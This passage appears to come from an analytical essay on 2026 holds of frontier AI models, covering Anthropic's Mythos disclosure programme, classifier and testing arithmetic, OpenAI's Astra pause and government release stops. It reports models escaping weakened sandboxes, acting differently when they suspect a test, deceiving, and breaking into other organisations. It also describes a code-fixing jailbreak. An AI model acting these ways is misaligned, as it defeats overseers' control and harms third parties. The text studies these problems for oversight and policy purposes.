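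Anthropic or one of the firms then checks whether a fix already exists and privately sends a detailed report to the maintainers, the people who look after the project. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws and had another 827 confirmed ones waiting to be reported. The 530 include 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers had asked for raw findings. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many are volunteers, and they were busy before Mythos. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, as saying that he already spent hours a day on security reports, many of them really good.

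The maintainers had patched 75 of the 530. Anthropic gave three explanations for why the number wasn't higher. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count may be too low. The reports also added to the workload of maintainers who could not keep up. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

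Anthropic's numbers don't cover what happens after maintainers publish a fix, including whether anyone installs it. Installing a fix for a library such as wolfSSL takes an extra step, because product makers must first add the patch to the products that contain the library.

Patching went much faster where one organisation controlled the code. In May Anthropic also reported that companies had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. It attributed the difference largely to these companies fixing their own software. They could make progress without Mythos.

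### The counts since May

Later counts cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with the 75 of 530. The right starting point for them is Anthropic's dashboard as of 22 May, when 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 projects and 97 of those flaws had been patched. Coopersmith (2026) shared these figures with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The latest numbers come from the dashboard's 2 November version (Anthropic, 2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, published an analysis between those dates, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

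| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | September (Garrity) | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | no matching count | 5,087 |
| Patched, on Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported flaws | 6% | – | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled between May and November, but was still only about one in eight. The share is low partly because some reports were recent, though this explains less of it than it did in May. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only about 39% of them after more than five months. The true figure could be somewhat better, since maintainers fix some flaws quietly, and nobody had checked 1,129 of those early reports,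 so some probably described no real flaw.

The security magazine Dark Reading reported in September that maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the findings. Garrity based that figure on the public ledger, where Anthropic lists findings one by one. He complained, fairly, that the ledger showed 202 fixes while the dashboard showed 421. Both are small shares of the 26,153 candidates, largely because nobody had yet checked or reported most of them. The percentage therefore reflects the speed of checking as well as the speed of repair.

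The ledger does make it difficult for Anthropic to exaggerate a finding after recording it. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the description is public, anyone can use it to check that the description hasn't changed.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for the findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own software, but the outside firms had also lowered many of the model's ratings in May. The headline counts of serious flaws are probably substantially too high.

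Garrity's doubts about false alarms are weaker. He questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the checked findings were real, noting that the ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to its details produces a new one. The same page, however, shows that the "real" findings include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity also cites Stenberg's experience with curl, where one of five reported flaws was a genuine vulnerability, a much lower rate than average.

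### Was Mythos better than what people already had?

Holding Mythos back would have protected nobody if cheap public models could do the same work. On the day of the announcement, the security company AISLE tested this by giving eight open-weight models one of the main flaws Anthropic had publicized. All eight identified it. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments developers use to price their models).

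This is good evidence that recognising such a flaw no longer takes a frontier model. But AISLE already knew which flaw it was looking for, while Anthropic's model had to pick it out of a huge amount of code without knowing whether there was anything to find. To compare the models on that task, a tester would have to give them whole projects and count the false alarms as well as the real flaws they found. The AISLE result also doesn't show that the small models could turn the flaw into a working attack.

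Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs a web page's code. In the results Willison quotes, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. But according to Anthropic's system card, nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. The blog flyingpenguin pointed out that Mythos's success rate fell from 72.4% to under 5% without those bugs, and that the test ran in an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of its defences. The test therefore showed that Mythos was much better at exploiting two particular bugs, but gave little evidence of how many others it could exploit.

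Mozilla's experience is more relevant to defenders. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, even though the earlier search had presumably removed some of the easier ones. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, which could explain some of the difference.

The AI Security Institute ran the main independent test of Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, notes that the simulated network had no defenders or defensive tools, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended network.

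### How long was Anthropic ahead?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. In May, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs. If the two models were about equally dangerous, Anthropic kept this level of hacking ability off the market for about two weeks after it announced Mythos, rather than nine.

The evidence that GPT-5.5 and Mythos were equal is thin. With only ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute also had a second simulated network, and Anthropic reported on 22 May that Mythos was the first model to get through both. Still, GPT-5.5 creates a problem for Anthropic's account. The company wrote in May that nobody had adequate safeguards for a model like Mythos. Unless GPT-5.5 was clearly less capable than Mythos, customers had already been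 able to buy such a model for a month.

Comparisons of general ability are no clearer, and they don't measure hacking ability, which was the reason for the hold. The writer Ramez Naam put Mythos on the same scale as other companies' models and concluded that Anthropic had moved from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the comparison was meaningful. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought it was meaningful but preferred to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models, and by that standard Mythos broke the trend.

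The lead over open-weight models was longer. Constantin notes that in October Anthropic judged GLM-5.3, the Chinese model from August, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting flaws. On 2 June Anthropic had forecast that many other developers would have such models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came close in less than three months, but one model does not refute a forecast about many developers.

The release of GLM-5.3 provides rough dates for the calculation in the previous section. Its weights became available around the end of the summer, six to seven months after Anthropic first had Mythos and nearly five months after the announcement. The hold therefore covered about 60% of the lead over a freely available equivalent if it began in February, or about 40% if it began in April. That is a respectable share for a single company, but the hold mattered only if GPT-5.5 and its safeguards left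 attackers noticeably worse off than Mythos would have.

### Access without permission

The hold did not keep all outsiders away from Mythos. Bloomberg News reported on 21 April that a few members of a private channel on Discord, a chat service, had gained access to the model on the day it was announced. They used details from a recent data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. In *AI #165*, thezvi listed the episode among that week's security failures.

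The intruders could use the model but had not stolen its weights, so Anthropic could cut them off once it noticed them. The danger depends on who gets in. A group of hobbyists may do no harm, but a criminal gang that went unnoticed for two weeks could find many flaws and keep exploiting them after it had lost access. Each new partner adds staff, contractors and passwords, so when Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200, it helped more defenders but also gave intruders more ways in.

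Restricting access let Anthropic turn people away. The New York Times reported in May that, at a conference in Singapore, a member of a Chinese think tank had asked for access to the model and the company had refused. American officials were almost certain that the Chinese government was behind the request, though China's embassy denied any connection. If the model had been generally available, someone in that position could have opened an account, perhaps under another name.

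### What Anthropic gave up

On 21 October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. He was replying on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a dispute over a leaked AI safety bill. Amodei listed the hold as one of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer.

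Constantin reports this as Amodei's own claim, made while defending his company's record. It is still plausible, because once GPT-5.5 was on sale, business customers who wanted the strongest available model had a reason to go to OpenAI, and Anthropic had nothing comparable to offer them until June. But Amodei gave no sum, and there were also gains. Partners were to pay for Mythos once their free use ran out, and the announcement brought Anthropic a great deal of attention.

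Holding back Mythos also put defenders outside the project at a disadvantage. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools for cyber defence, while about 200 organisations were getting Mythos. Bloomberg News reported in May that the French developer Mistral was building a model for banks that had been left out. An earlier general release would have let all these defenders search their own code, and the companies that used Opus 4.7 show how fast an organisation can repair software it controls. The case for the hold is that an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find and fix all the dangerous ones, so giving both the model at the same time favours the attacker where repairs are slow.

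### What would have happened without the hold?

Some of the repairs would have happened anyway. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic told them. VulnCheck describes another case, in which AISLE found a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Both examples also show a risk of the slow queue, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw, and that person may be an attacker.

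Other repairs probably needed Mythos, but it is less clear that they needed the hold. Anthropic could have searched open-source code from February and released the model in April. The hold gave partners nine more weeks to work before the public had the model. That is a long time for a company like Mozilla, but it was not nearly enough for the volunteers, who had patched only 97 of 1,596 reported flaws with less than three weeks left before Fable 5 went on sale. The release date evidently depended on when the safeguards were ready, not on when the repairs were finished.

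Holding the model back probably also made the warning more credible. Hours after the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of large banks to a meeting, and several banks began testing the model. Regulators in Canada, Japan and Australia held similar meetings. Anthropic could have published the same evidence alongside a normal release, but a company is easier to believe when it declines to sell its best product. It is unknown how much the banks improved their defences afterwards.

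The available data on attacks show no surge. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI and confirmed attacks using 14 of them (1.3%), about the usual rate for all flaws. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that far more flaws were being published, but that the number exploited was not growing from year to year. The security company Brinqa found the same pattern at Microsoft, whose monthly fixes rose from 167 in April to 966 in September. In each of those months, attackers were already using at most two of the flaws when Microsoft published the fixes.

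Supporters of the hold can see this as success, because defenders found far more flaws and attackers did not keep up. The numbers also fit the sceptics' view that the danger was never as great as Anthropic claimed. They exclude undetected attacks, and criminals who can get in with a stolen password don't need a new flaw.

Researchers have no comparison group that would let them tell these interpretations apart. Anthropic held back one model, once, and the delay applied to every potential target at the same time. Even defenders without access to Mythos heard the warning. Comparing the projects Anthropic searched with those it didn't would be a partial substitute, but Anthropic chose widely used software, which attackers also prefer.

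GPT-5.5 is the closest there is to a test of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos in April. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, which has at least some of the same abilities, from late April, and these counts showed no wave of newly exploited flaws by September. That is some evidence that an April release of Mythos would not have led quickly to disaster. It is weaker evidence about a release without adequate safeguards, since OpenAI could monitor and block its customers, and Anthropic's partners had already fixed some of the flaws those customers might have exploited.

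## What can a lab fix while it waits, and who decides that the wait is over?

A developer can use a delay to make its misuse classifiers more accurate, seal off its test environments, protect the model's weights from theft, and train the model to stay within its instructions. So far the developer has almost always decided for itself when this work was good enough. Outside evaluators now work inside some developers, but those developers haven't announced any arrangement that lets the evaluators end or extend a delay. Governments can stop a release, and the United States did so for 18 days in June 2026.

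### How accurate does a misuse classifier need to be?

When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June, it said the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". It also admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes react to harmless requests. This is hard to avoid when almost all requests are harmless.

Suppose customers send a model 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are malicious. The table compares two imaginary classifiers:

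| | Before the hold | After the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked by mistake | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Malicious requests missed per day | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | about 50,000 | about 10,000 |

Even the better classifier blocks about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one. A developer can make a classifier stricter or more lenient at any time, but reducing one kind of error this way increases the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier, and a delay gives the developer time to collect new examples, retrain and test again.

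A mistaken block does less harm if the customer still gets an answer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the newer Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead.

The 5 missed requests in the table understate the danger from someone who keeps trying. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a criminal who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If it catches 99%, the chance is 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each refusal, but the developer can close the account long before the twentieth attempt. Monitoring accounts may therefore matter as much as improving the classifier.

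Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and the company stated that the safeguards were just as robust. The claim about robustness matters more, because a developer in the example could also cut 50,000 blocks to 22,500 by making the first classifier more lenient and missing more attacks. The total would be almost the same whether or not the classifier missed more attacks, since fewer than 100 of the blocks concern malicious requests. Customers can notice that a model refuses less often, but they have to rely on the developer to tell them whether it still stops attackers.

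### What can a clean test prove?

Before release, a developer tests whether the model and its safeguards fail. If it runs n independent trials and sees no failures, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, a true failure rate above about 3/n. This limit comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failures when the true rate is p, equal to 0.05.

So 300 clean trials put the failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. At 10 million requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean 10,000 failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean trials, and even then there could be up to 10 failures a day.

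The formula also depends on the trials resembling the requests the model will get. Rather than picking requests at random, an attacker searches for a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the safeguards, which he can then reuse and share. A model could pass 3,000 trials and then fail almost every time for people who know the right wording. Developers therefore also pay people to attack the model and build programs to attack it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both, along with repeat tests of every jailbreak found earlier. But if a team searches for a month and finds nothing, no formula turns that result into a failure rate for a cleverer team.

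Testing is also less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This drop may overstate the progress made in those five months, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, also voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

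If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, more trials of the same kind only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Anthropic tries to address this by also monitoring the model during training, reading records of how its staff use the model, and studying its inner workings. None of these methods gives a simple upper limit on the failure rate, such as 3/n.

### OpenAI's hold on GPT-6 Astra

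OpenAI held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development in August 2026 because of an earlier break-in and Astra's own ability. Other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company had taken about a week to notice. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements had to stop.

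The levels come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI stopped and restarted different work at different times. It paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) links the slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* notes that the largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted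 a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

Part of the work was ordinary computer security. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI added monitoring of its agents and isolated its test environments more strictly to stop models from getting out and breaking into other companies. This kind of work suits a short delay because engineers can estimate how long it will take and check whether a network connection is closed.

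OpenAI also used the time to find out how dangerous Astra was. The model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because some of those flaws may have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. During this test, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

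It then had to show that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI published two comparisons with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for hacking help refused in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model tried to attack nearby security systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |

The model failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests, down from 41%. OpenAI's separate classifiers may catch some of those. For the second test, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and placed tempting targets nearby. It ran this test without its usual safeguards to see what the model itself would do. A result of zero is encouraging, but if OpenAI ran, say, 100 such tests, the true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 3%.

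The table compares two models, so it doesn't measure what the hold achieved. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, some of which changed the earliest phase of training. Most of that work must have been done before August. The clearest results of the delay are the isolation, the monitoring and the evidence that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking functions. Everyone else got a model with additional monitoring. If the monitoring program detects that Astra may be exceeding its authority, it stops the task. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before Astra continues. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes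 interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. In internal tests, the model had reportedly become more deceptive and worse at staying within its authorized scope.

Only four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and stressed how reliably it stayed within its scope. The reversal suggests that a developer can't assume good behaviour will carry over from one model to its successor, even when the two have nearly the same name. The developer has to repeat the tests for each model, which may cause an unplanned delay.

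Fixing a model's tendency to deceive is also much harder to schedule than building a better firewall. More training may reduce it, or may teach the model to deceive in ways the tests don't detect. A developer that delays a model for this reason can't honestly promise a release date, and before release it needs stronger evidence than a good score on the test the model previously failed.

### Anthropic's three holds in November

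In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described three holds. Each postponed something different:

| What Anthropic postponed | What it wanted to improve first | Expected end |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | Protection of the weights, and alignment | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers | No date given |
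| Full internal use of one frontier model | Testing, monitoring and controls | No date given |

Press reports often conflated these holds. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei correctly on each hold, but opens by describing a six-week delay to the release of the company's latest model. The six-week delay applies to the pretraining of a model that does not exist yet. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) correctly states that this delay does not affect the models already on sale.

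Anthropic says that during the pretraining hold it is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work from the teams that train new models and run existing ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that dozens of others had already moved, and that the company is setting up highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. Better security can protect the new weights from the day training starts. Six weeks is less certain to improve alignment much, because nobody can test a model's behaviour before training it, but researchers could use the time to develop better training methods and try them on existing models.

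The second hold, a pause on the general release of new frontier models, is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's releases that month. On 9 November, three weeks before the essay, Anthropic put Fable 5.2, its most advanced model, on general sale. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* notes that Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, went only to vetted organisations.

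The pause most likely concerns models stronger than Fable 5.2. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that the classifiers were not yet at the standard "more capable models require". Anthropic had claimed only that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as those of Fable 5.1, which could be enough for Fable 5.2 but not for its successor. Alternatively, Fable 5.2 may have been one of the launches that Anthropic pushed back, with that part of the pause over by 9 November. Amodei calls the pause recent but gives no date or model names in that passage, so both readings are possible.

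Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reports that Anthropic also deliberately held back certain research skills when training the new models. These skills could directly speed up AI development, so the company kept them at about the level of the older Opus 5.5. This approach lets a developer sell a model sooner, provided it can weaken a dangerous skill without harming the model's other skills.

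The hold on internal use applied to one frontier model, and staff could still make limited use of it. This hold is separate from the 14-day wait for research on stronger models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees the 14 days as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance.

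### Should the company decide for itself?

A developer that sets its own conditions can apply them quickly and knows its model better than anyone else. It also loses money every week it waits. Anthropic tried to set its conditions in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version included a promise to pause development as well as release if the safeguards weren't ready in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this promise in its original form. It argued that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

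This argument has some merit, since a company that waits does lose some of its lead. But the promise lapsed just as stronger models made it more likely to matter. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* had pointed out in May 2025 that such policies are voluntary, and that a company that breaks its own faces no outside penalty beyond possible damage to its reputation.

Much depends on whether a company chooses caution when the evidence is unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not tell whether the model would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, because, as its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, the company wanted to "bias towards caution" in such cases. OpenAI did the same in August 2026, when it tightened its controls on Astra before it had established that the model was Critical.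 But neither company required proof that the safeguards would work before it released its model, and such proof would be hard to get because of the arithmetic of testing.

A company can at least make its conditions specific. At the end of August, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after its models had broken into other organisations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old work. Such criteria are better than a fixed date because a team can't meet them just by waiting. In November, by contrast, Amodei promised to extend the pretraining delay if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Steven Adler, who had already asked for something more predictable, told Fortune in September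 that companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

Labs face strong pressure to end a hold early. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A 14-day pause on that work is a small but real sacrifice, while a pause of several months would go against the plan Anthropic has just presented to investors.

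### What can embedded evaluators add?

In September, Amodei proposed that frontier companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. Johnson reports that by the end of November, Anthropic's evaluators included METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and the consulting firm Accenture.

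METR had already used inside access to make an estimate that nobody could have worked out from public information. It reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and thought that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

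thezvi welcomed the commitment to embedded evaluators but found that companies were not granting the full access they had promised. He blames the companies' trade secrets more than bad faith, because keeping those secrets makes outside access expensive and annoying. He also doubts that tests or audits have much effect if nothing happens when a company fails them.

It also matters who picks the evaluators. Anthropic invited METR in, and an organisation that relies on a company's goodwill for access has some reason to keep its criticism mild. *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion from September, covered METR's "monopoly on trust" and possible alternatives, including a kind of jury duty for AI researchers.

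Evaluators are best placed to settle questions of fact. They could check when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining and when it did, or whether anybody used a new model for forbidden research during the 14 days. It is harder for them to decide whether missing one attack in a hundred is acceptable. That depends on how much harm the attack would do and how much the public would benefit from the model, and evaluators have no special authority to weigh one against the other.

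### When a government stops a release

The best-known hold imposed from outside a lab came from the American government. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Both models went offline, and the order lasted until 30 June.

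thezvi, in *AI #173*, traces the order to a jailbreak that Amazon had reported to the government. Officials called Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they felt he wasn't taking the matter seriously. The jailbreak was simple. Fable refused to hack a server, but if a user gave it a program and asked it to fix the code, it found the weaknesses. The user could then work out how to exploit them.

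The government wanted Anthropic to fix this before Fable returned. thezvi considers that impossible, because a model that can write secure code has to be able to recognise insecure code. He is right that no classifier could separate attack from defence using the request alone, since an attacker and a defender can send the same words and the same program. The developer then has to help both, refuse both, or find out who is asking. The demand therefore gave Anthropic no clear target, unless the government would accept less than a complete fix.

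The benefit of the order is doubtful too. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had easily found the same weaknesses, so the demonstration showed little added risk. But Fable may have been able to do more with the same wording than one easy demonstration revealed, and officials may have known more than they made public. The episode shows that a state can stop a release within hours, even without a law written for the purpose.

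The European Union has such a law. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model first, which gives the developer more warning than Anthropic had in June. But the power covers only the European market, so if a model stays available elsewhere, an attacker abroad can still use it against a European hospital.

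Amodei wants the United States to have a permanent power as well. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published two days before the Commerce Department's order, reports his view that releases of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". In November he extended the idea to training, suggesting that the government could either limit the computing power companies use for AI research or block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He prefers the second approach because it rewards companies for building safer technology, and suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. According to Tech Trenches, he also wants every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one.

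Only weeks before, Anthropic had been lobbying for something much narrower. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that would have let only the Commerce Department ask for a halt, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The bill required an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A judge would be a useful check on an order like the one in June. But "imminent" is a hard condition to meet for a new model, because the danger is usually a small chance that somebody will eventually do great damage with it. It is hard to see how a government could have met that condition with Astra in August, when even OpenAI was not sure what the model could do.

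A power to stop a release also needs an official who is willing to use it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democratic and one Republican member of Congress, would give a new Commerce Department official emergency shutdown authority. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi warns that if this official chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could, because the bill would permanently override state rules.

### Can outsiders tell whether a hold is real?

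Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't check the dates of Anthropic's pretraining delay. The same complaint applies to how the delay ends, because Anthropic alone will decide when the work is finished. The products that earned money that autumn, including Fable 5.2, went on sale as usual. Nobody has announced that an evaluator will check the 14-day rule, or that Anthropic will publish a log of which research projects used a new model.

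Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay and more than three weeks before its shares began trading. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned investors there that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. This is the strongest reply to the claim that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity, because a company doing that would probably not have first mentioned it as a risk to investors. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something.

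But the prospectus is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's reasons. It attributed the delay to the need to protect weights and intellectual property from theft, while the essay a month later also mentioned alignment. Preventing theft serves safety, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards, and profit, because a competitor could copy an expensive product. An outsider can't separate the two motives, and perhaps Anthropic's managers can't either.

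How much the delay sets Anthropic back is also hard to judge from outside. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given how short the leads among American companies are. However, Anthropic might make up some of the time later with more computing power, and a late start doesn't necessarily delay the finished model by as much. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence of the delay's effect because, as Tech Trenches notes, a large index was adding the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy.

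OpenAI's hold on Astra was easier to check. OpenAI had published the definition of a Critical model before it decided that Astra was one, it released some test results when it ended the hold, and customers could see that certain functions were missing. Still, *Path to Astra* does not give a refusal rate that the model had to reach. OpenAI judged 91.5% sufficient, but outsiders cannot know whether it would have accepted 85%.

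## Which dangers does waiting leave in place?

A developer that holds back a model controls only its own release. Another company can still release an equivalent, a thief can copy the weights, and the model can do damage during the developer's own tests. A rival's release cuts short the benefits of waiting, and a longer wait leaves more time for theft and accidents.

### When one release is enough

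If several developers have reached the same dangerous capability, the public stays protected only while all of them wait. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why such joint restraint tends to fail in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each member judges for itself whether the action would do good. The most optimistic member then determines whether the action is taken, so the group acts too often, even if every member is unselfish and unbiased.

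Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each of five labs has a 0.2 chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, all five judge correctly with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one lab releases the model is therefore 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. For N labs that each err with probability p, the formula is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

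If one of the five labs decides to wait whatever its own estimate says, the other four can still make the mistake, and the risk falls only from 67% to 59%. Each further lab that commits to waiting lowers the risk by more than the one before, so a hold by one company achieves the least when no other lab has committed. Once four labs have committed, the risk is down to 20%, and the fifth lab's commitment removes the rest.

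The 67% figure is probably too high for real labs. They run similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers, so they will often make the same mistake. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance of a release would be only 20%. But labs earn money from a release, which could push each lab's chance of error above 20%.

Bostrom and his co-authors also assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, but the value of releasing an AI model often depends on who releases it and how. A model hosted behind good classifiers is less dangerous than the same model offered as a free download, and the company can withdraw it if the release turns out to be a mistake. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was withholding Mythos could have been an instance of the curse only if the two models were about equally dangerous and OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

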